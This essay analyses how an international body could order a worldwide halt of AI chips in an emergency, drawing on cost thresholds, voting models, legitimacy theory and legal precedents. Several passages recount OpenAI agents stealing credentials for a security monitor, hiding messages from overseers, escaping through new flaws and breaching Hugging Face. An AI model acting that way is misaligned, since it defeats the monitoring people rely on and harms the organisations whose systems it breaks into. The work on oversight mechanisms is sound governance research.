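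Suppose a halt costs C and would avert a loss of L if the emergency is real, which has probability p. Ordering the halt costs C in either case and avoids an expected loss of p × L, so it is worth ordering when p is greater than C/L. If a halt costs $10 billion and would avert $200 billion of damage, the body should order it when the chance of a real emergency is above 5 per cent.

L covers only the damage the halt would prevent. If the order comes after half of the preventable damage has occurred, L is half as large and the deciders need twice the probability to justify the same halt. A slow procedure therefore makes the order harder to defend, even when the evidence is good.

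The test also rules out halts for small emergencies, because when C is larger than L, a halt is not justified even if the emergency is certain. The two incidents of 2026 did some damage, but almost certainly much less than a worldwide shutdown would have done.

Estimates of L for a serious emergency are guesses. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes him as saying the damage could be "hundreds of billions of dollars". A halt would avert only part of that, because some hijacked computers would keep working without the AI chips.

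People who think a runaway system could kill everyone will set L much higher. If L is $1,000 trillion, a $10 billion halt would be worth ordering on a chance of 1 in 100,000, and almost any alarm would justify a halt. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small from a few hours of evidence. A body that halted the world's chips every few weeks would also soon lose the power to do so, and C should include that loss. Still, two council members who agree about the evidence can disagree about the order because they assume different values of L. Governments would do better to argue about L while they negotiate the treaty, and write the resulting threshold into it.

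### What a mistaken halt would cost

The simplest estimate of C is the revenue AI companies would lose. Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, or about $184 million a day. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at roughly $50 billion in September, or $137 million a day. A three-day halt would cost the two companies a combined total of a little under $1 billion.

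Cloud companies would lose revenue as well. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* gives revenue for the same quarter of $33.2 billion for Microsoft's Azure and $30.7 billion for Google's cloud division. Three days of their combined revenue is about $2.1 billion. Much of that is unrelated to AI, and some comes from AI companies paying for computing, so adding the total to the first figure would count that part twice. But the total leaves out Amazon, the largest cloud provider.

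Customers' indirect losses would be larger, and the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 gives some idea of how much. The security company sent out a defective update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the insurer Parametrix estimated the losses of the 500 largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes* gives a worldwide figure of $15 billion.

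A chip halt might cost less than that. The Windows computers that failed in 2024 ran check-in desks and hospital records, and AI chips do less of that kind of work. Technicians also had to repair many of those computers by hand, whereas operators could restart most of a data centre remotely. The treaty would also exempt essential services, and good exemptions could make a large difference, since health care accounted for about $1.9 billion of the $5.4 billion. But a halt would last for days, and businesses depend on AI more each year. For a 72-hour halt, $10 billion is a reasonable working figure, though the true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

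### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a real emergency comes once in ten years. A detector catches 99 per cent of real emergencies and raises a false alarm on one ordinary day in 1,000. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so the detector will raise between three and four false alarms for each real emergency. Only about 21 per cent of its alarms will be real.

If emergencies are rare, even a small error rate on ordinary days can make most alarms false. About 73 per cent of alarms would be real if emergencies came every year, but fewer than 3 per cent would be if they came once a century. Nobody knows which frequency is closer to the truth, because no emergency of this kind has happened yet.

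The council can be justified in halting on an alarm even when about four in five alarms are false. If C is $10 billion and L is $200 billion, the threshold for halting is a 5 per cent chance that the alarm is real, and the actual chance is 21 per cent. If L is only $40 billion, the threshold rises to 25 per cent, and the council should not halt on the alarm alone.

Checking each alarm before ordering a halt reduces the total cost of halts and missed emergencies, unless missed emergencies are very expensive. Suppose certifiers confirm nine out of ten real alarms and reject nine out of ten false ones. About 71 per cent of the alarms they confirm will be real, but the share of real emergencies missed will rise from 1 per cent with the detector alone to 11 per cent. If L is $200 billion, the check would reduce the total cost from about $48 billion a decade to about $34 billion. If L is above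 roughly $340 billion, the check would increase the total cost, because the additional missed emergencies would cost more than the halts it avoids.

These figures leave out the time the check takes. Suppose an alarm has a 21 per cent chance of being real and certifiers could settle the question for certain in a few hours. Waiting would avoid a needless $10 billion halt in 79 cases out of 100, saving $7.9 billion on average. Waiting is worthwhile unless it adds more than about $37 billion to the damage from a real emergency. OpenAI's agents needed most of a day to gain control of several groups of machines, so a check of three or four hours looks reasonable against a program of similar speed. A day-long check would be much harder to justify.

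### How votes filter mistakes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority is more reliable than its members if each is right more often than wrong and they judge independently. Suppose a council has 15 such members, and each correctly judges whether a halt is needed 80 per cent of the time. If a halt requires nine votes, the council passes 98 per cent of needed halts and 0.08 per cent of needless ones.

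If five of the members have a veto and nobody abstains, all five must vote in favour, which happens in 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of real emergencies. At least four of the other ten must also vote in favour, and in a real emergency they almost always will. The council therefore passes about 33 per cent of needed halts and 0.004 per cent of needless ones. The vetoes stop roughly one more needless halt for every 1,300 needless halts proposed, but they also stop about two thirds of the needed ones.

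On these numbers, the veto does far more harm than good. But real members do not judge independently or always vote honestly, so the table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Members' behaviour | Nine votes: needed halts passed (%) | Nine votes: needless halts passed (%) | With five vetoes: needed halts passed (%) | With five vetoes: needless halts passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and honest | 98 | 0.08 | 33 | 0.004 |
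| Shared records mislead everyone in one case in ten | 88 | 10 | 29 | 3 |
| The five veto holders always vote together | 87 | 2.4 | 80 | 2.4 |
| One veto holder always votes no | 96 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, all members rely on company records that indicate the opposite of the truth in one case in ten, and they vote accordingly. The nine-vote council now passes 10 per cent of needless halts, more than 100 times as many as before. Forged records are a realistic risk. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

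If the veto holders tend to agree, vetoes block fewer needed halts than the simple calculation suggests. When all five always vote together, the council with vetoes passes 80 per cent of needed halts, nearly as many as the council without vetoes. But the United States and China do not vote together, and they have strong reasons not to do so on AI.

Dishonest votes are a much bigger problem for a council with vetoes. A single member that always votes no, to protect its own industry or to punish a rival, barely affects a council that needs nine votes out of 15. If that member has a veto, no halt ever passes. Abstention lets more halts pass when veto holders are honest. If those who wrongly doubt an emergency abstain half the time instead of voting no, the council passes about 59 per cent of needed halts.

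The independence assumption therefore overstates how well a nine-vote council would prevent needless halts, and the honesty assumption overstates how likely a council with vetoes would be to order necessary ones. Better evidence from separate sources would correct the first problem, but it wouldn't stop a government from voting no when it already knows the emergency is real.

Short deadlines can leave some members still waiting for instructions when time runs out. If four of the 15 are, nine votes must come from the other eleven, and a council without vetoes passes only 62 per cent of needed halts. If the default is reversed, so that it takes nine votes to stop a halt, nearly every needed halt goes ahead, but so do 38 per cent of needless ones. By the same test as before, with members of equal skill, the reversed default does less expected harm whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds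 C/L. If 21 per cent of alarms are real, L must be more than about five times C.

### Why short, renewable halts lower the threshold

The council can also reduce C by ordering a shorter halt. Part of the cost of a halt comes from stopping and restarting, and the rest grows with its length. Suppose stopping and restarting costs $4 billion and each day costs another $2 billion. A three-day halt then costs $10 billion and a 30-day halt $64 billion. If either would avert $200 billion in damage, the alarm needs at least a 5 per cent chance of being real to justify the short halt and 32 per cent to justify the long one. A 21 per cent chance would therefore justify only the short halt.

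On the same assumptions, a one-day halt would still cost $6 billion, well over half the cost of a three-day halt. Recovery from an outage can also be slow. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reports that it took until 24 July, five days after the CrowdStrike failure, for more than 97 per cent of the affected Windows systems to come back online. If a one-day halt had to be repeated twice, the total cost would be $18 billion and the program would have two chances to spread.

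Continuing a halt avoids those restarts, and each renewal lets the council apply the test to new evidence. Suppose the alarm had a 21 per cent chance of being real, and a three-day search would find unauthorised copies in 90 per cent of real emergencies. If inspectors find none, the probability that the alarm is real falls to under 3 per cent. Since the chips have already stopped, three more days would cost only $6 billion, so the threshold for renewal is 3 per cent if L is still $200 billion. The probability is slightly below the threshold, so the council should let the halt end. If inspectors find copies that nobody can explain, the council should renew the order at once.

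A short limit risks ending the halt before anyone understands the emergency. On 5 July, OpenAI took offline a software service that its agents had broken into and fixed the flaws it had found. Its managers did not yet realise that the agents had been using the service to leave one another messages. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day the agents started a new message board and began reaching the internet through a different flaw, and by the weekend they were inside Hugging Face. Before it lets a halt lapse, a council should therefore ask investigators how the program got out, as well as whether they can still find it.

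## Whether an outvoted state should obey, and whether it would

A council that orders a halt on good evidence may still have to outvote a host state that reads the evidence differently. Suppose Malaysia votes against the halt, loses, and still believes the alarm is false. Whether it should close its data centres anyway depends on the council's authority, but its decision will depend mostly on its interests. A government may defy a council it had good reason to obey, or obey one with no real authority out of fear.

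### When an order deserves obedience

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate if it has a right to rule. This requires that its officials be morally justified in making rules and penalising disobedience, and that the states it addresses have a reason to comply whether or not they agree with a particular rule. A club member who has agreed to follow the rules has such a reason even if he thinks one of them is silly. If the council were legitimate, Malaysia would have a reason to close its data centres even if it thought the order was a mistake.

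Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, require a moral reason to comply, or at least not to obstruct others who comply, but not a strict duty to obey every order. This is less than philosophers usually require when they discuss the authority of a state. In a later article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), they add that an order can be so bad that it carries no authority, such as a ruling that lets governments strip a minority of all civil and political rights. An order to switch off hospital machines without any exemptions might be bad enough, but a mistaken 72-hour halt with sensible exemptions would not.

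Having the right to rule is different from being widely believed to have it. Buchanan and Keohane think an international body usually needs that belief too, because states that reject its authority will not cooperate. For example, Russia and China refused to accept that UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy, democratic states must consent to an institution and go on consenting. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, it must provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, and its conduct must broadly match its stated aims and procedures. Outsiders must have enough information to judge all this, and there must be a way to revise whom the institution answers to. An institution can fail some of these conditions and still be legitimate, but its claim is stronger the more of them it meets. Buchanan and Keohane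 reject two simpler tests. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto, and a weak state's consent often means little because it has no real choice about joining. Requiring a worldwide democracy would rule out every existing institution.

This standard gives special weight to the consent of democracies, so China's signature would add little to a halt agency's right to rule, but it would make a halt much more likely to work.

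### The four rules against this standard

In their 2011 article, Buchanan and Keohane apply the standard to the Security Council's decisions on the use of force. They criticise the Council because it negotiates in secret, no court can review its decisions, and a permanent member faces no real consequences for misusing its veto. They still judge it legitimate, partly because research suggests that its peacekeeping works, but they deny that it has exclusive authority. They argue that if an institution repeatedly fails at a task that justifies its existence, obstructs others and is unlikely to improve, others may try to build a better one, provided the risks are acceptable.

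On this view, states should normally obey a halt that the Council orders, but a veto would not make it wrong for other states to arrange a halt of their own. The argument relies on the Council's record of failure. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* cites its inaction during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which contributed to at least 500,000 deaths. The argument is weaker for AI than for mass atrocities because the Council has not yet failed to order a chip halt that the world needed.

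Under weighted voting, whether an outvoted state should obey depends largely on whom the agency answers to. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. An agency that weighted votes by compute would similarly answer to the United States, although people elsewhere would share the danger. The standard does not require equal votes, but Malaysia would have a better reason to accept defeat under a double majority, because most of the other members would also have had to support the halt.

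An agency head who acts first has a weaker claim to obedience based on consent, because voters have almost no influence over an international official. Explaining the decision publicly can partly make up for this. The duty to answer every warning with a signed decision would help, especially if the agency published those decisions as well as sending them to the council.

Automatic triggers do well on consent because states accept the condition in advance. But if the certifiers repeatedly saw the condition met and found reasons not to certify it, the agency would no longer be following its own procedures. States would then have less reason to obey when the certifiers finally did make a finding.

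Buchanan and Keohane recommend similar advance consent for military intervention. A fragile democracy would name the states that could send troops if someone overthrew its government by force, and its elected government could cancel the arrangement at will. A halt treaty could not let states cancel at will, because a host state that expected to lose a vote could cancel just before it.

### Accountability before and after the decision

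A government would find it easier to obey quickly if the people who raised the alarm had to answer for it later. Buchanan and Keohane worked out such a scheme in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) for war against a danger that is not yet imminent. As with a chip halt, the evidence is uncertain and waiting can do harm.

A state that wants to attack must first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It must then present its evidence to the Security Council and agree that an impartial body will examine the case afterwards. If the body finds that the state's claims were inaccurate or its actions disproportionate, the state faces sanctions. States that opposed the action can also face sanctions if the body finds against them. A powerful state might refuse to pay compensation, so the article suggests holding its assets in escrow from the start.

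If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has similar procedures for holding both sides to account.

The most useful part of this scheme for a halt is that it can penalize either side. A government would risk losing money if it exaggerated an alarm to idle a rival's machines or denied a real emergency to protect its own companies. Even if reviewers could not tell whether the halt had been needed, they could compare what each government told the council with its own records from the time.

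However, penalties might discourage honest warnings. An official in Dublin with worrying but incomplete records might stay silent if a mistake could cost Ireland a billion dollars. The treaty should therefore penalise deception and recklessness but not honest error.

*Governing the Preventive Use of Force*, a 2005 reply to Buchanan and Keohane, disputes their case for preventive war. A common moral objection to such wars is that they kill people in a country that has not yet done anything wrong. This objection is much weaker against a halt, which can be ordered without accusing the host state of anything and should kill nobody if the exemptions work.

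The fallback to a coalition of democracies is less useful. Such a coalition could meet much of the 2006 standard and still be unable to stop any chips in China. By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane were themselves sceptical of the idea, because China and Russia would probably see the coalition as a hostile alliance. One of them had attended meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in 2007 where Chinese participants found a similar American plan entirely unacceptable.

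### Emergency powers that become permanent

A state might accept one halt but fear that the power to order it will grow. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen finds that some emergency powers become permanent while others shrink once the crisis has passed. He argues that the outcome depends mainly on whether supporters or critics are more convincing about whether the power is proportionate to the need.

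The World Health Organization provides an example of each outcome. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, advised travellers to avoid affected places and publicly criticised China for withholding information. She had no clear authority to do either. The outbreak ended within months, and in 2005 governments gave her successors formal powers to declare emergencies and recommend travel measures. After the flu pandemic of 2009, by contrast, the organisation had to defend its existing powers against accusations that it had overreacted.

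A halt that seems to work may therefore threaten the limits on the agency more than a halt that fails would. After a success, the agency's head could credibly ask for longer halts and fewer exemptions, and few governments would want to argue. Some of those requests might be justified, because the first emergency could reveal gaps in the treaty.

### The Kadi judgments

In October 2001, a Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. All states had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence against him, and he could not take his case to an independent body at the UN.

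Kadi challenged the EU regulation. In 2005 an EU court held that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a UN Security Council decision. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi, because the EU had violated his rights to a hearing, to effective judicial review and to property. It did not rule on the Security Council's resolution.

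The Court of Justice also accepted that the authorities did not have to warn Kadi before freezing his money, since he could have moved it. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. Warning every customer before a halt could likewise give the program time to move, so the owner of a data centre could instead get its hearing immediately after the shutdown.

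The EU then gave Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept him on its list. He won again in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in July 2013. It ruled that the authorities must be able to support with evidence at least one reason that is enough to justify the listing, and that the listed person does not have to prove his innocence. The UN committee had already removed him in October 2012, eleven years after listing him.

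Legal challenges such as Kadi's also helped change the UN's procedure. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. Since 2011 a reversed default has protected people on the list, because the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the matter to the Council.

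If the EU carried out a halt by regulation, the owner of an Irish data centre could rely on these judgments to challenge it. Even a Council order would not guarantee obedience within Europe. A judge could end the halt there by suspending the regulation for three days. A treaty could reduce this risk by providing a quick hearing of its own, which would give judges less reason to intervene.

### Safeguards for a halt

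Malaysia would have a much stronger reason to obey if it could see the evidence. The certifiers should publish a summary with every finding, and the full record within, say, 30 days. They would have to withhold details that might help the program hide or let someone else repeat the attack. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, so that buyers reasonably assume the worst.

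The halt should also expire automatically. The 72-hour limit in the sample clause would end it without anyone having to admit a mistake. Kadi spent eleven years on a list that did not remove names automatically, so it was up to him to get the measure ended.

Independent review needs two stages. A small panel could decide within hours whether a hospital's machines belonged on the exempt list. An ordinary court would be too slow for this, since Kadi waited almost seven years for his first victory. After the halt, a full review would decide whether the evidence had justified it, who had misled the council, and how much compensation owners should receive. Neither the council nor the certifiers should choose the reviewers.

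Finally, the agency should not be able to extend its own mandate. The council could renew a particular halt by the stricter vote that the treaty requires, but raising the maximum length of a halt, adding new kinds of machine or loosening the conditions for ordering one should require ratification by member states.

The emergency powers could lapse after six years unless members renewed them. Governments would then have to discuss the powers regularly, even when nothing alarming had happened. But a large member could demand concessions for renewing them, or let them lapse shortly before an emergency.

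### Why a losing state might comply

None of these safeguards forces Malaysia to close its data centres. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006), Maggi and Morelli ask when a government will obey a vote it has lost if nobody can compel it to. In their model, the members of an organisation repeatedly decide whether to act together, and each action works only if every member takes part. Each member expects to favour some proposals and oppose others, but doesn't know in advance which ones.

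An outvoted member can refuse and avoid a loss now, but the others will then stop cooperating. It complies if its loss today is no greater than

δ/(1 − δ) × U.

Here U is the average gain a member expects from each future decision. The discount factor δ is the weight a government gives to the next decision compared with the present one. δ is lower if the government is impatient, expects to lose office soon, or thinks the next decision is far away.

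Suppose a joint action by three governments brings 1 unit to each government that favours it and takes 1 unit from each that opposes it, and every government is equally likely to be on either side. All three favour the action in one case out of eight, for a total gain of 3. Exactly two favour it in three cases out of eight, for a total gain of 2 − 1 = 1. Majority rule is therefore worth 3/8 + 3/8 = 0.75 per decision, or 0.25 for each government. Unanimity is worth only 0.125 for each, because it blocks the action when only two are in favour.

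Majority rule is twice as valuable, but only if the outvoted government complies. That government will accept a loss of 1 if 0.25 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 0.8.

If governments value each year at 95 per cent of the year before and make one decision a year, δ is 0.95. Future cooperation is worth 4.75, and the loser complies. If the organisation decides only on halts, and considers one every ten years, δ falls to about 0.6. Future cooperation is then worth only about 0.37, so the loser refuses. In that case, the three governments do best by requiring unanimity.

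In this model, a halt agency that raised its required majority from 60 to 85 per cent would not make an outvoted host state any more likely to obey, because that state would have just as much to gain from refusing. Only a unanimity rule would help, since no state could then be outvoted.

Giving the agency other regular work could make an outvoted member more likely to obey. Maggi and Morelli predict that majority rule will be more common in organisations that decide more often. If an AI agency also allocated access to shared compute and agreed on safety standards, a member would lose more by breaking with it over a halt. In the example, annual decisions make the relationship worth 4.75 to a member, so it would accept a loss of 3 from a halt but not a loss of 10. This fits the paper's finding that an organisation may do best with majority votes on low-stakes issues and unanimity on high-stakes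 ones.

Compensation can have the same effect. In the ten-year case, the two winners could each pay the loser about 0.35 after it complied. The loser's net loss would fall from 1 to 0.3, which is less than the 0.37 it would lose by refusing. The winners would also prefer paying 0.35 to ending the arrangement. But payments cannot sustain majority rule if governments care too little about the future, because the winners would then refuse to pay.

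The model fits a halt well in one respect, because one host state's refusal can keep the program running. Its assumption that members are equally likely to win or lose fits much less well. The United States and China know that a halt will nearly always hurt them more than it hurts others, so they have less reason to accept losing one vote in the hope of winning the next.

The assumed punishment, ending all cooperation, may also be too severe. If the other governments instead responded to a refusal by requiring unanimity, the refusing government would lose only 0.125 per decision, and the discount factor needed for obedience would rise from 0.8 to about 0.89. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the offender as a more credible punishment, but expelling the United States from a halt agency would remove most of the chips from the agency's control.

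### The European Union's refugee quotas

The EU tried to enforce a majority decision in 2015. More than a million asylum seekers and other migrants reached Europe that year, most of them through Greece and Italy. On 22 September, EU interior ministers voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from those two countries to other member states over two years. An earlier decision covered another 40,000 people. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the larger plan, and Finland abstained. The EU later reduced the combined target to about 98,000.

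By the end of the programme, governments had taken in about 34,700 people, 35 per cent of the reduced target. The table gives approximate European Commission figures for Poland and for the countries that opposed the plan or abstained.

| Country | Vote on 22 September 2015 | People allocated | People taken in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Against | 2,691 | 12 |
| Hungary | Against | 1,294 | 0 |
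| Romania | Against | 4,180 | 728 |
| Slovakia | Against | 902 | 16 |
| Finland | Abstained | 2,078 | 1,980 |
| Poland | In favour | 6,182 | 0 |

The four countries that voted against the plan together took about 8 per cent of their allocation. But a country's vote did not determine what it did later. Romania voted against the plan and still took far more people than the other three opponents. Poland voted for it, but a government elected a month later rejected the commitment, and Poland took nobody. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, governments that expect to lose office give the future less weight, so their promises are less reliable.

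Disobedience caused part of the shortfall, but the programme also covered only nationalities whose asylum claims usually succeeded, and fewer eligible people registered than planners had expected.

Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost in September 2017. On 2 April 2020 the European Court of Justice ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law. It rejected their argument that their responsibility for public order and internal security allowed them to disregard the decision altogether. By then the programme had been over for two and a half years. The court ordered the three governments to pay legal costs but could not fine them in that case. The Commission would have had to bring another case to seek a fine, and the governments had nothing left to carry out.

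The EU is a hard test for majority rule because it can enforce decisions much better than a halt agency could. It has a permanent court, makes hundreds of joint decisions a year, and was paying Poland several billion euros a year more than Poland paid in. Poland put little of that value at risk by refusing to comply, because the other members were not going to end the common market or expel it over refugees. It therefore had less reason to comply than those benefits might suggest under Maggi and Morelli's formula.

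EU leaders agreed in June 2018 that the distribution of people rescued at sea should be voluntary. In 2024 the EU adopted rules that let a government pay instead of accepting asylum seekers, at a standard rate of €20,000 a person. That option would be of limited use in a halt, because a payment from Malaysia would not stop a program running in Malaysian data centres.

### What a coalition could do about refusal

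States that want a halt can try to make it harder for others to refuse. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence could work without every country if its members controlled the chip supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all AI chips in a few factories. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, dominate the market for the special memory the chips need.

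Coalition members would deny chips and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out, and ban imports of those countries' AI services. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power and help with the cost of monitoring. Existing chips outside the coalition would wear out or become obsolete. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could move from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

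The threat to cut off chips could be enough to make Malaysia obey a halt. Suppose Malaysia would lose 1 unit by obeying, and 0.1 units in every later year if it were cut off from new chips. If it values each year at 95 per cent of the year before, those future losses are worth 1.9 units today, more than it would lose by obeying. It should therefore obey even if it expects little other benefit from the agency. The threat works only if Malaysia believes the coalition will keep the ban in place after the emergency, when chip companies will be asking to sell there again.

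Supply controls cannot stop a country from using chips it already has, so they have no effect during a 72-hour halt. This matters less for the MIRI team's main purpose, because building a new generation of systems takes years. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years. Refusing to sell chips can affect competition over periods that long.

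A coalition could use its power over companies and networks within hours. If Malaysia refused to issue the order, the US government could instruct American companies to shut down their data centres there, although Malaysia would see this as a serious intrusion. Other governments could tell network operators to stop carrying traffic from data centres that were still running. A copy of the program in those data centres would keep running, but it could not spread or do damage elsewhere as easily.

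These measures depend on American cooperation. If the United States refused, other countries could not realistically disconnect it from the internet, because too many of their own services run there. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory stop supplying American chip companies, but they rely on the United States for trade and, to differing degrees, for military protection. China, which makes some of its own chips, could also withstand a ban better than Malaysia could.

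The MIRI team recognises the problem and treats the participation of countries with many advanced chips as vital. It acknowledges that partial adoption makes war more likely. Cautious countries would slow down while others carried on, and the coalition might need increasingly intrusive measures to stop the countries that continued. Coalition members who doubted they could stop a rival's project might abandon the agreement and join the race. As one example of outside pressure, the team cites North Korea, which kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

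A short halt makes escalation more dangerous because it leaves no time to try mild measures first. Sanctions can take months to hurt, so a coalition that insisted on obedience within a day would soon consider cyberattacks or military strikes. The targeted government might not know whether an intrusion into its data centres was meant only to remove the program or was the start of a wider attack. *The Preventive Use of Force* quotes the political scientist Inis Claude's comparison of the Security Council veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit", a safeguard that a coalition would bypass if it attacked a great power for refusing a halt.

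It is safer to agree in advance that a state's refusal can lead to disconnection, loss of supplies and financial penalties, but does not in itself justify force. States would keep whatever right of self-defence they already had. Without force, the program might survive longer in a country that refused, and some of the people it harmed would live in other countries.

A host state that can keep its own chips running and withstand these penalties has a veto in practice, even if the treaty gives it none. The United States clearly has one today, and China probably does too. Malaysia has much less power to refuse as long as its data centres depend on foreign owners and suppliers. Voting rules can still influence a state with a practical veto, because openly defying a large majority after seeing the evidence is harder than blocking a proposal in private.
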